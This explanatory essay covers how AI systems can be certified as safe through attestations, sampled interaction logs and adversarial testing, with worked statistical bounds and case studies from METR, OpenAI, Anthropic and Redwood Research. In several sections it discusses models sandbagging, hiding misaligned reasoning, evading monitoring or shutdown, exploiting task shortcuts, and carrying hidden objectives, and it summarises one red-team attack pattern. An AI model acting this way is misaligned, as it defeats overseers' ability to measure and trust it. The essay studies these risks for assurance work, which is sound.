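# Certifying AI systems as safe by attestation, sampled interactions or adversarial testing

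## What a safety certificate claims and what is offered as evidence

A safety certificate for an AI system is a statement, by a body other than the user, that a named version of the system meets a stated safety claim under stated conditions. The certifier is the person or body that issues the certificate and answers for it. The practice is much older than AI. Independent inspectors already vouch for company accounts, food and consumer products, and two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, maintain a shared vocabulary for this work. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a third party issues the statement only after evidence has been gathered, reviewed for suitability and adequacy, and found to demonstrate that the object meets the stated requirements. The statement conveys assurance but does not by itself create a contractual or legal guarantee.

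Most people who rely on certificates cannot examine the systems themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers, and explains that publication alone would not serve them because many of the relevant details are confidential and take an expert to interpret. Their needs differ. A public agency buying an assistant would rather share one good examination than pay for its own. An insurer needs to tell careful developers from careless ones before setting a premium, and some insurers now exclude harm from AI altogether. A firm that deploys a system may later have to show a court that it took reasonable care. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so their account of the demand is not neutral.

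Some works define "third party" more loosely than others. ISO/IEC require a third party to be independent of the provider and to have no interest as a user, and they count an outside consultant whom the provider controls as part of the provider. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, ask only that the assessors be outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, that definition would include another department of the same company, though they plainly mean an external body.

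### Naming the version, the use and the claim

Suppose an assistant answers patients' questions about medicines in one million conversations a day, and its maker claims that it gives at most 1 dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations. A certifier who said only that the assistant was "safe" would tell patients almost nothing, because no one could say which observation would prove the certifier wrong. The maker's figure is a better starting point, but it depends on what counts as dangerous. For example, it is unclear whether an answer counts if it omits a warning, or if it is correct for adults but wrong for a small child. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators first define precisely what they are measuring and acknowledge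 what they leave out. That definition limits what anyone may conclude from the result.

The version needs the same care, since patients use a whole system rather than a model alone. A model is the trained network that produces the text. The system is that network plus whatever the maker has put around it, such as standing instructions, filters on questions and answers, a database of medicine leaflets, and rules that route some questions to a different model. Brundage and colleagues warn that changing any of these additions can alter the risk while the model stays the same, and that a certifier may examine a test configuration that differs from the one the public uses. A model that refuses harmful requests in a plain chat window may still cause harm once a developer connects it to tools and lets it take many steps in a row. Good controls may also keep the risk low when a model has worrying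 tendencies.

A model's test results can depend heavily on the set-up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran models on simulated cyberattacks and raised their budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to report the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, its safeguards and its "harness", the software that supplies the prompts, keeps the memory and handles retries. A certificate that gave only the model's name would omit most of this information.

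The certified version of a system may also be replaced. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many applications run on models owned by another company, which may update them without notice. If the medicines assistant runs on a licensed model, its maker may not know when the certified version was replaced. Brundage and colleagues would have every certification specify the model version, the safety configuration and how users reach the system, along with criteria for which changes require a new examination. They concede that the field has not agreed on how large a change has to be. Under ISO/IEC's older definitions, the body that issued a statement can at least suspend it temporarily, for all or part of its scope, or withdraw it.

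Lee and colleagues treat a system as acceptably safe only for a given context of operation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise asks evaluators to approximate the prompts, interaction style and difficulty of real use in their tests. A certifier who has tested the assistant only on adults' questions in English knows little about how it handles a hurried parent asking in poor English about a dose for an infant.

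### Checking the maker's claim or examining the system afresh

A certifier can start from the developer's own work or assess the system independently of it. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming whether a particular claim is true, and "evaluation" for measuring or characterising the properties of a system or of the company that runs it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, similarly distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's own work from those in which outsiders choose the methods.

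Suppose the maker of the medicines assistant has tested it on a set of pharmacists' questions and reports a good score. To verify the score, a certifier reruns the test, reads the scoring rules and checks whether the maker's conclusion follows. The Frontier Model Forum reports that reruns often find subtle problems, such as coding errors in the original test and scores that shift when the wording changes slightly. A review of the method may also show that a test meant to measure the ability to build biological weapons measures general knowledge of microbiology. But the certifier is still using the maker's questions, so if none of them cover children's doses, even a flawless rerun won't show whether the assistant gets those doses right. Brundage and colleagues add that some claims are too trivial to be worth verifying, such as a company's claim that it thought about safety before release.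 They want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well.

Kim and colleagues would also examine how the maker designed, built and deployed the system. They start from the widely shared premise that process shapes behaviour, but acknowledge that their framework does not attempt to establish a causal link between the two. A certificate about a maker's procedures is therefore different from one about the assistant's answers.

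ISO/IEC's vocabulary distinguishes verification, which confirms the truthfulness of claims about events that have already occurred or results already obtained, from validation, which confirms the plausibility of claims about an intended future use. Patients care about next month's conversations, so a certifier who has verified last month's results, however carefully, must still infer how the system will behave, and can show only that the inference is plausible.

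### Rate, resistance and absence

Safety claims about AI systems come in three kinds, and the medicines assistant could carry any of them.

A rate claim puts an upper limit on how often a stated failure occurs in ordinary use. An example is the maker's figure of 1 dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations. A single dangerous answer does not refute this claim, because the claim allows for some. The claim assumes a definite set of conversations, those that patients really have, in which dangerous answers could in principle be counted.

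A resistance claim is a claim that an attacker with stated skill, access and time will not make the system fail. For example, the maker might claim that a person without technical training, using the ordinary chat window for one working day, will not get the assistant to recommend a dose above the licensed maximum. One success within the stated limits refutes the claim, so its strength depends on those limits. In tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, experts at the UK AI Security Institute found an attack pattern that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, then built a custom harness to preserve the pattern and reapply it from turn to turn. OpenAI concludes that testing with simple prompts supports only a claim about simple prompts, and that too generous a budget can overstate the danger.

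An absence claim is a claim that the system lacks some property altogether, for example that the assistant has no hidden objective, such as steering patients towards one manufacturer's products. Claims that a model cannot do something harmful are also absence claims, and developers make them often. The Frontier Model Forum gives as a typical safety claim that a model cannot meaningfully assist with the development of biological weapons. It also lists treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws in such reasoning. One of the sample conclusions in Brundage and colleagues is worded more carefully. It reports that auditors, in three weeks and through an ordinary programming interface, found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This is a claim about what a search found, and a reader can judge how thorough the search was.

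There is least guidance on claims that a system lacks a particular tendency. OpenAI leaves aside how third parties should evaluate misalignment, and the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes tests of how a model is inclined to behave.

A system can satisfy one kind of claim and fail another. The assistant might meet its rate claim but still fail when given a phrase that no patient ever types. It might also withstand every attacker, yet confuse two similarly named drugs for ordinary patients several times a day. A hidden objective that stayed dormant until some future date would not affect the error rate or the resistance to attack before then.

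### Attestation, interaction logs and direct examination

The assistant's maker gives the certifier statements from 200 satisfied users, each of whom has had 20 conversations with the assistant. The maker also submits records of 10,000 conversations in which a grader found nothing dangerous. A grader is the person or model that reads an interaction and decides whether it contains a failure. The third piece of evidence is a report by outside testers.

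The users' statements are attestation, which is a person's or organisation's statement that something about the system is true, offered as evidence in itself. ISO/IEC use the same word differently, for the certifier's final statement. Attestation can also come from a company's management. Brundage and colleagues include among an auditor's sources the signed statements in which management confirms facts about the company's own activities, and note that brief audits take such statements largely at face value.

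The 10,000 records are interaction logs. Each log contains what someone asked the system and what it answered. If the system is an agent, meaning it acts through tools, the log also contains what it did.

In direct examination, the certifier's own people choose the inputs, run the system and follow up on what they see. Adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, is direct examination in which skilled testers try to make the system fail. How deeply they can test depends on their access. With black-box access they can send inputs and read outputs, as a customer can. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity as it computes an answer. Brundage and colleagues describe an intermediate level, gray-box access, which may include the model's written reasoning or samples of internal logs but not the full weights. The outside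 testers' report on the medicines assistant counts as direct examination only if the testers worked for the certifier. If the maker hired them, the certifier has only their account of an examination until it has seen their transcripts or repeated their tests.

Two questions separate these kinds of evidence: who chose the interactions, and who observed them.

| Evidence for the assistant | Who chose the interactions | Who observed them |
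|---|---|---|
| Statements from 200 users | The users, for their own purposes | The users; the certifier receives only their verdict |
| 10,000 interaction logs | Patients wrote the questions; whoever drew the sample decided which conversations to hand over | The grader, afterwards, from the record |
| Outside testers' report | The testers, who could follow an answer with a harder question | The testers, as it happened |

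Someone also has to choose which logs to use as evidence, which is easy to overlook. ISO/IEC define sampling to include selection by a fixed procedure, an automated system or professional judgement, and allow one party to select the material and another to collect it. A random draw by the certifier and a set of logs hand-picked by the maker's sales department would both count as samples. Testers choose what to try, so they can examine cases that patients seldom raise, but the share of their attempts that succeed does not measure how often patients receive dangerous answers.

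Reviewing the same interactions more closely can change a test's result. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that in some of the apparent successes the model had exploited a shortcut instead of doing the task. When METR stopped counting those runs as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

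## Attestations from users, experts and developers

An attestation counts as evidence to the extent that people would be likelier to make it about a safe system than about an unsafe one. If a maker's friends would praise its system in either case, their praise tells a certifier nothing, even if they mean every word. Bayes' theorem makes the rule exact:

odds after the statement = odds before it × (probability of the statement if the system is safe ÷ its probability if the system is unsafe)

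The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one.

The 200 satisfied users of the medicines assistant have had 4,000 conversations in total. Suppose the true rate of dangerous answers might be 1 in 10,000, or 100 a day, rather than the claimed 1 in 100,000, or 10 a day. The probability that all 4,000 conversations are free of dangerous answers is 0.99999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 0.96, at the claimed rate and 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 0.67, at the higher rate. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.4, and a certifier who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the claimed rate a probability of 59%.

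This assumes that users recognise a dangerous answer when they get one. Many will not. People ask about a dose because they do not know it, and an answer that omits a warning looks complete to someone who has never heard of the danger. If users notice 30% of dangerous answers, the probability that all 200 report no trouble is 0.99 at the claimed rate and 0.89 at the higher one. The ratio of these probabilities falls to 1.1, and the certifier's confidence in the claimed rate falls from 59% to 53%.

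Users can discredit a claimed rate by complaining far more easily than they can support it by not complaining. If users notice 30% of dangerous answers and never raise a false alarm, at least one complaint from the 200 is more than nine times as likely at the higher rate as at the claimed one. However, complaints can discredit the claim only if they reach the certifier.

The maker chose these users because they were satisfied. Even if 1 conversation in 10 contained a dangerous answer, about 12% of people with 20 conversations each would have seen none, so a maker with 2,000 such customers could expect to find about 240 who had seen none. The maker could therefore collect the 200 statements at almost any failure rate, which means their likelihood ratio is close to 1. To use them as evidence, the certifier has to know how many users the maker approached and what the others said, or draw the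 sample of users itself.

The calculation also fails if the users share a source. Each user's 20 clean conversations have a likelihood ratio of only 1.0018, and it takes 200 independent users to raise the combined ratio to 1.4. If all 200 are repeating what one pharmacist told them after 20 conversations of her own, their combined ratio is still only 1.0018. A milder form of the problem occurs when the users are patients of one clinic who keep asking about the same few medicines, so their conversations repeatedly test the same few answers.

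### What a witness is in a position to know

An attestation adds nothing if the witness was never in a position to learn the fact. This holds whether testimony deserves belief only as far as experience has shown such witnesses to be reliable, as David Hume thought, or may be accepted unless there is some reason for doubt, as Thomas Reid held. A patient who has had twenty conversations with an AI assistant can report that it was polite and that she came to no harm she knows of. She cannot vouch for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and she could not tell from her screen whether the assistant quietly favours one manufacturer's products.

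Experts can overreach in the same way, and American psychiatry has a rule against it. In 1964 *Fact* magazine asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, was psychologically fit for the office. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule*, 2,417 replied and 1,189 called him unfit. The magazine put the latter figure on its cover, though it was fewer than one in ten of the psychiatrists approached. Goldwater later won a defamation suit. In 1973 the association adopted the Goldwater Rule, which makes it unethical for a psychiatrist to offer a professional opinion on a public figure without examining that person and obtaining proper authorisation. The rule was still in force in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Can Doctors Diagnose Donald Trump From Video Clips?* (2026).

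Critics deny that an examination is always necessary. *The Goldwater Rule*, an analysis led by Emory University psychologist Scott Lilienfeld, concludes that the rule may once have been defensible but now rests on dubious scientific assumptions. Lilienfeld's team argues that the rule's defenders have overlooked research that casts doubt on unstructured interviews, and research on the validity of biographical facts and reports from people who know the person. Lilienfeld has said that examining someone directly is often unnecessary for those who compile other valid sources, such as interviews with family and friends (Emory University, 2017).

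Martin-Joy (2017), in *Interpreting the Goldwater Rule*, documents that the American Psychiatric Association accepts opinions based on records in many settings. Its ethics committee decided in 1983 that a psychiatrist could ethically testify about a defendant's competency from medical records alone. The committee also allowed psychiatrists to make diagnoses from records for insurers trying to establish whether illness had led to a suicide. Martin-Joy argues that if the rule covers only comments to the media, its sweeping principle begins to look insubstantial, but if it covers every setting, much of psychiatrists' routine work becomes ethically problematic. In 2017 the committee accepted assessments of public figures for national security officials, but called publicly available information an insufficient basis for them.

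These objections show that experts need not always meet the subject in person, but they do little to defend the 1,189, most of whom could have known Goldwater only from the news. The useful test is whether the expert's information would have been different if the answer had been different. An engineer with the medicines assistant's full training records and a large random sample of its logs might give a well-founded opinion without ever typing a question, but a professor who had read only the maker's publicity could not. An hour's unplanned chat with the assistant would add less than it seems to, because it resembles the unstructured interviews that Lilienfeld's team distrusts. An expert's attestation is hard to evaluate unless it includes what the expert examined, how, and for how long.

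Attestations can be weak evidence even when they come from experts who work with a system every day. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model had become too capable for most of the company's tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judges that survey inadequate for the purpose. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so respondents who put the chance at 40% had to give the same answer as those who put it at 0.1%.

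Five of the 16 participants at first gave some other answer. Anthropic followed up with these five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) lists the miscount as a significant issue in the original version of its review. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It also objected that the survey framed the capabilities as ones "that we don't expect to see". These features all make a reassuring result more likely even if the model is dangerous, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation.

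METR's own randomised trial gave it a further reason for doubt. Its *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August recounts that experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. If people misjudge how much a tool has already helped them, their forecasts of what it could do in three months deserve little weight.

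### What only the developer knows

Developers know things that no outside test would show. The maker of the medicines assistant knows whether a drug company's marketing leaflets went into the training data, whether its engineers taught the model to conceal an ability, and whether an unpublished test went badly. For some absence claims, the developer may be a certifier's only source.

METR began asking for facts of this kind when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI answered a new "assurance checklist", and METR reports that the answers made it more confident that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's written reasoning were not misleading.

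METR sent OpenAI the checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model, on 5 November 2025 and had answers to the most critical parts five days later. It was assessing the risk that AI would speed up AI research more than tenfold and the risk that AI systems would acquire resources and evade shutdown on their own. METR concluded that another six months of development would pose low risk of either if existing trends held. That conclusion depended on several assumptions that METR could not establish by testing, and METR published a summary of what OpenAI had told it about each.

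| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated |
|---|---|
| Training had not given the model an incentive to hide information or otherwise make METR's results misleading | Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities; no direct training pressure had pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not far better than its predecessors at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | The measured capabilities fitted the trend in computing power used for training; there was no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning harder to monitor than METR would assume |
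| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | No known evidence directly contradicted METR's core results; OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy chance to sabotage evidence-gathering, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight |
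| METR's upper limit of 20 hours for the time horizon of models over the next six months was reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information bearing on the limit |

OpenAI's statements about training affect how much METR's other evidence is worth. METR examined 81 transcripts in which the model's reasoning was visible and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming on purpose. But the transcripts might have looked the same if OpenAI had trained the model to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning, and METR had to rely on OpenAI's word that it had not.

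OpenAI's assurances give more indirect support on the question of deliberate underperformance. Only OpenAI knew how much computing power had gone into training and what gain in ability to expect from it. METR's own measurement lends some credit to the claim of a steady trend, since it put the new model's time horizon at about 2 hours 40 minutes, against 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The other statement, as METR summarises it, concerns GPT-5's reasoning, so METR had to assume that it also held for the new model.

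METR could partly check whether OpenAI had held back a better way of running the model by trying OpenAI's own Codex software, which gave worse results than METR's usual set-up in preliminary tests. Beyond that, much depends on the checklist's wording, because "known" evidence means only what was known to whoever answered it, and a technique that improved performance by a fifth might not count as a drastic improvement.

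The assurances about sabotage describe how OpenAI used the model, a practice the company could soon change. They supported METR's assumption that the model had little opportunity to interfere with OpenAI's evidence or safeguards. However, "some human oversight" could mean anything from reviewing every action to glancing at a few.

METR based the 20-hour limit on a forecast. It had projected past trends to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had built similarly capable models 60 days before release. Confidential information from OpenAI made METR more confident that 20 hours was a safe limit. Readers cannot assess that information, so they have to trust both OpenAI's word and METR's interpretation.

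METR writes of the whole table, "We have not independently verified these statements", and it assumed they were true for its assessment. Its conclusion is therefore conditional on OpenAI's answers, and any certificate based on it would have to state that condition. Financial auditors similarly do not treat management's answers as sufficient on their own.

METR then extended the practice from single models to whole companies. Its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November set out a plan for periodic assessments that would draw partly on information requested from developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies supplied information about how they used AI agents internally and monitored them, and privately reported incidents of misbehaviour. They also described their models' architecture, and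 METR concluded from this that the most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible.

By June 2026 the questionnaire had become part of ordinary testing before release. OpenAI supplied updated answers to its key claims for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose time horizon METR could not measure robustly with its own tests. METR says it needs such information because training meant to remove bad behaviour may only teach a model to evade monitoring. It argues that testing before release cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

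### What makes a statement worth more

A developer can be honest and still be wrong about its own training. Many safety researchers want developers not to reward or penalise a model for its written reasoning, called its chain of thought (CoT), because a model under that pressure may learn to hide its intentions. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed this reasoning to the scoring process in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models. In the same piece, Redwood commended OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the mistake. OpenAI later ran an automated scan of its past training and found a similar error in recent models, so an OpenAI manager who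 had signed an assurance to the contrary before the scan could have been sincere but wrong.

OpenAI investigated the effects of accidentally grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning and concluded that the error had probably done little harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but shows how much the strength of OpenAI's argument depends on trust in the company. The argument looks very reasonable if readers assume that the facts OpenAI left out would support its case, and somewhat weaker if they disregard whatever OpenAI asserts without showing the evidence. The reviewer calls it "absolutely not convincing" for readers who suspect OpenAI of reporting selectively.

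A certifier can depend less on trust by changing the conditions under which a developer signs. Suppose a developer with sound training would sign a given assurance 95 times in 100. If a developer whose training has a hidden fault would still sign 80 times in 100, because the question is vague or nobody has looked, the signature is only 1.2 times as likely to come from sound training as from faulty training (its likelihood ratio). If the developer with the fault would sign only 10 times in 100, the ratio is 9.5. These figures are invented, but they show that a signature becomes stronger evidence mainly when false assurances are harder to give.

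Specific wording makes an attestation easier to check. A company can say that it trains its models responsibly whatever it has done. But if it says that no scoring process had access to a named version's reasoning in any training run between January and May, a single record can prove it wrong, so whoever signs has a reason to check first. Precise questions also expose confusion inside the company. Redwood attributes the exposure of Claude Opus 4's reasoning to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid such exposure at all, and credits METR and Anthropic with clearing the matter up.

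If an attestation names its signatory, the certifier can judge whether that person was in a position to know. The head of training, unlike a press officer, can answer for the training runs and tell the certifier which colleagues supplied the facts. Penalties for falsehood deter lying, but they do less to prevent honest mistakes unless they also apply to people who sign without making reasonable checks. If the penalties are very harsh, lawyers may insist on adding "to the best of our knowledge", which removes much of the benefit of specific wording.

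Protecting whistleblowers makes false statements more likely to be exposed. Suppose 20 employees know that an assurance is untrue, and each decides independently whether to tell the certifier. If fear of dismissal keeps each employee's chance of speaking to 1%, there is an 18% chance that the certifier will hear from at least one of them. If protection raises each employee's chance to 10%, that probability rises to 88%. Silence from protected staff is therefore some evidence that an assurance is true, but it is very little evidence where employees have signed agreements that forbid them to talk.

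Spot checks can catch honest errors too, because they do not depend on anyone inside the company noticing the problem. Redwood estimates that inspecting 100 random samples of what the scoring process received would probably have revealed Anthropic's 8% error, provided the inspector knew what to look for. A random set of 100 samples would miss an error of that size only about once in 4,000 attempts. But a separate error in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 1 sample in 10,000, and 100 samples would have found it at most 1% of the time. For errors that rare, Redwood suggests concentrating some checks on the most influential stages of training. It also proposes an automated test that alters only the model's reasoning and checks whether the score changes.

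## How much a clean sample of interactions can prove

A random sample of interactions without a single failure puts an upper limit on how often a system fails. Suppose each conversation with the medicines assistant has the same small probability p of containing a dangerous answer, whatever happens in the others. One conversation is then clean with probability 1 − p, and n conversations are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The certifier decides how much luck to allow for, usually 5%, calls this figure α, and solves

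(1 − p)ⁿ = α

for p. The solution, p = 1 − α^(1/n), is the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate still compatible, at the chosen confidence, with a random sample that contains no failures. At any higher rate, so clean a sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is close to −ln α ÷ n. Since ln 0.05 is −2.996, this gives the shortcut 3/n at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence it becomes 4.6/n.

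The maker's 10,000 clean logs are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At one million conversations a day, that rate would mean 300 dangerous answers daily, compared with the 10 that the maker claims. To support the claim of 1 in 100,000, the certifier needs about 300,000 clean logs.

The 95% describes the certifier's method, not the probability that this particular assistant meets its claim. If a system fails more often than claimed, a certifier who always applies the rule will accept it at most 5% of the time. The rule also often rejects good systems. An assistant whose true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 would get through 300,000 conversations without a failure only 5% of the time, and one ten times safer would do so 74% of the time. A maker who wants to be fairly confident of passing therefore needs a system much safer than the claim.

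The certifier needs more logs if the grader misses some dangerous answers. If the grader catches 70% of them, failures appear in the record at only 0.7 times their true rate, so the certifier needs about 430,000 logs instead of 300,000. If one failure turns up, the sample must be large enough that a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would have only a 5% chance of producing one failure or none.

| What the certifier finds | Logs needed to support 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence |
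|---|---|
| No failures, with a perfect grader | About 300,000 |
| No failures, with a grader that catches 70% | About 428,000 |
| One failure, with a perfect grader | About 474,000 |
| One failure, with a grader that catches 70% | About 678,000 |

The certifier has to choose the sample size and the number of failures she will allow before she looks at the logs. Suppose she plans to check 300,000 logs, finds one failure, and then extends the sample to 474,000, hoping to find no more. This gives a system just over the limit two chances to pass, so she will accept it about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

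The grader's 70% is also an estimate. If it comes from a trial in which the grader caught 70 of 100 known dangerous answers, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 62%, which would raise the number of logs required from 428,000 to about 480,000. More seriously, the certifier can measure the grader only on failures that somebody has already recognised. If the grader can't detect a dangerous drug interaction and the people who checked it don't know about it either, the certifier won't find the problem however many logs it samples. False alarms are easier to handle. A grader that wrongly flags 1 safe conversation in 1,000 will produce about 300 false alarms in 300,000 logs, and a pharmacist can review those.

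### When the arithmetic holds

The calculation assumes that the certifier drew the logs at random from all the conversations she wants to vouch for. If the maker had removed every complaint from the logs, they would be no better evidence than the statements of the 200 users it chose. Even a random sample will almost never include a failure that only a very unusual input triggers.

The certifier's bound also assumes that conversations fail independently, which can be badly wrong when logs come in groups. Suppose the 10,000 logs are the complete histories of 500 patients with 20 conversations each. If every conversation carries the same risk, the grouping makes no difference. But dangerous answers may reach only certain patients, such as those taking a drug that the assistant gets wrong. The bound then depends on how often an affected patient receives a dangerous answer.

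| How dangerous answers fall | Highest overall rate compatible with 500 clean histories | Dangerous answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in every conversation | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| In 1 of every 20 conversations with an affected patient | 4.7 in 10,000 | 470 |
| In half of an affected patient's conversations | 30 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| In all of an affected patient's conversations | 60 in 10,000 | 6,000 |

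In the last row, 20 conversations with one patient are no more informative than a single conversation. The certifier has in effect observed 500 patients, so the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. If she instead draws 10,000 single conversations at random from the whole day's traffic, the bound returns to 300 a day.

Finally, the system and its use have to stay the same. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous answers only about children's doses, in 1 of every 1,000 conversations on that subject, and those make up 1% of all conversations. The overall rate is 1 in 100,000. If a winter flu outbreak raises their share to 5%, the rate rises to 5 in 100,000, even though the software hasn't changed. Engineers have long known of this problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calls it a truism that the reliability of an operating system differs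 greatly from one site to another. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

Repairs change the system too. After correcting a dangerous answer that the certifier found, the maker may want to discount that failure and keep the clean logs. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that the harm it might do has no upper limit. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure arising from it. A cautious certifier would therefore restart the count of clean interactions after a repair.

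### Failure rates too low to test

The number of clean trials needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate, so very low rates soon become impossible to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini considered the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This requirement is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

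Under one model, if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability they should assign to it surviving a further t hours is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would need to have watched a billion already, which is about 114,000 years.

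Finding and fixing faults during the test does not help enough. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose makers repaired it after each failure. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average had risen to 1,054, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Testers tend to meet the frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of running.

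Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail, and a tester running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years. They also fitted a curve to data from an experiment in which programmers had removed faults from six programs one at a time. If the curve held, finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

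*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the zero-failure formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. US traffic kills 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so the answer at 95% confidence is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the 3/n shortcut, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers.

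The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. This requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would have to drive even farther, because deaths would be rarer. By the same rule, a certifier who wanted to measure the medicines assistant's rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it was below a limit, would need about 9.6 million conversations if the true rate were 1 in 100,000. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough for them if the cars had none. If the cars had as many as human drivers do, Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring the rate would take tens or even hundreds of millions of miles, depending on the precision.

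Testing an AI assistant avoids some of these difficulties, because a certifier can run thousands of copies at once, whereas a car has to cover its miles in real time. Butler and Finelli noted that if a system received only one input a day and a tester could try each input in a tenth of a second, a one-in-a-billion requirement would take about 1.3 years to test. But they added that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it, and the same is true of medical advice. At two minutes a conversation, a pharmacist would need 10,000 hours, or more than five working years, to read 300,000 logs. An automated grader is faster, but the certifier then has to allow for its mistakes.

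According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends this kind of testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### What earlier evidence can save

A certifier usually knows something about a system before she opens the logs, perhaps how its maker built it and how earlier versions performed. She can use Bayes' theorem to combine this evidence with the logs. To be conservative, she can state only the prior belief she can defend and assume the worst about everything else.

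Suppose she is 90% sure, before reading any logs, that the assistant fails no more than once in a million conversations. She has no view about the remaining 10%. The most awkward possibility is that this 10% lies just above the claimed limit of 1 in 100,000, because a system there would fail the claim while producing clean logs most easily. She also assumes that the 90% lies exactly at one in a million. Her odds that the claim is true start at 9 to 1, and after n clean logs they are at least

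9 × e^(0.000009 × n).

The odds reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%, after about 83,000 clean logs instead of 300,000. If the certifier had started 80% sure, she would have needed about 173,000 logs. At 50%, she would have needed about 327,000, which is more than 300,000 and so saves nothing. At 95%, she would have needed no logs, so the certificate would depend entirely on her initial belief.

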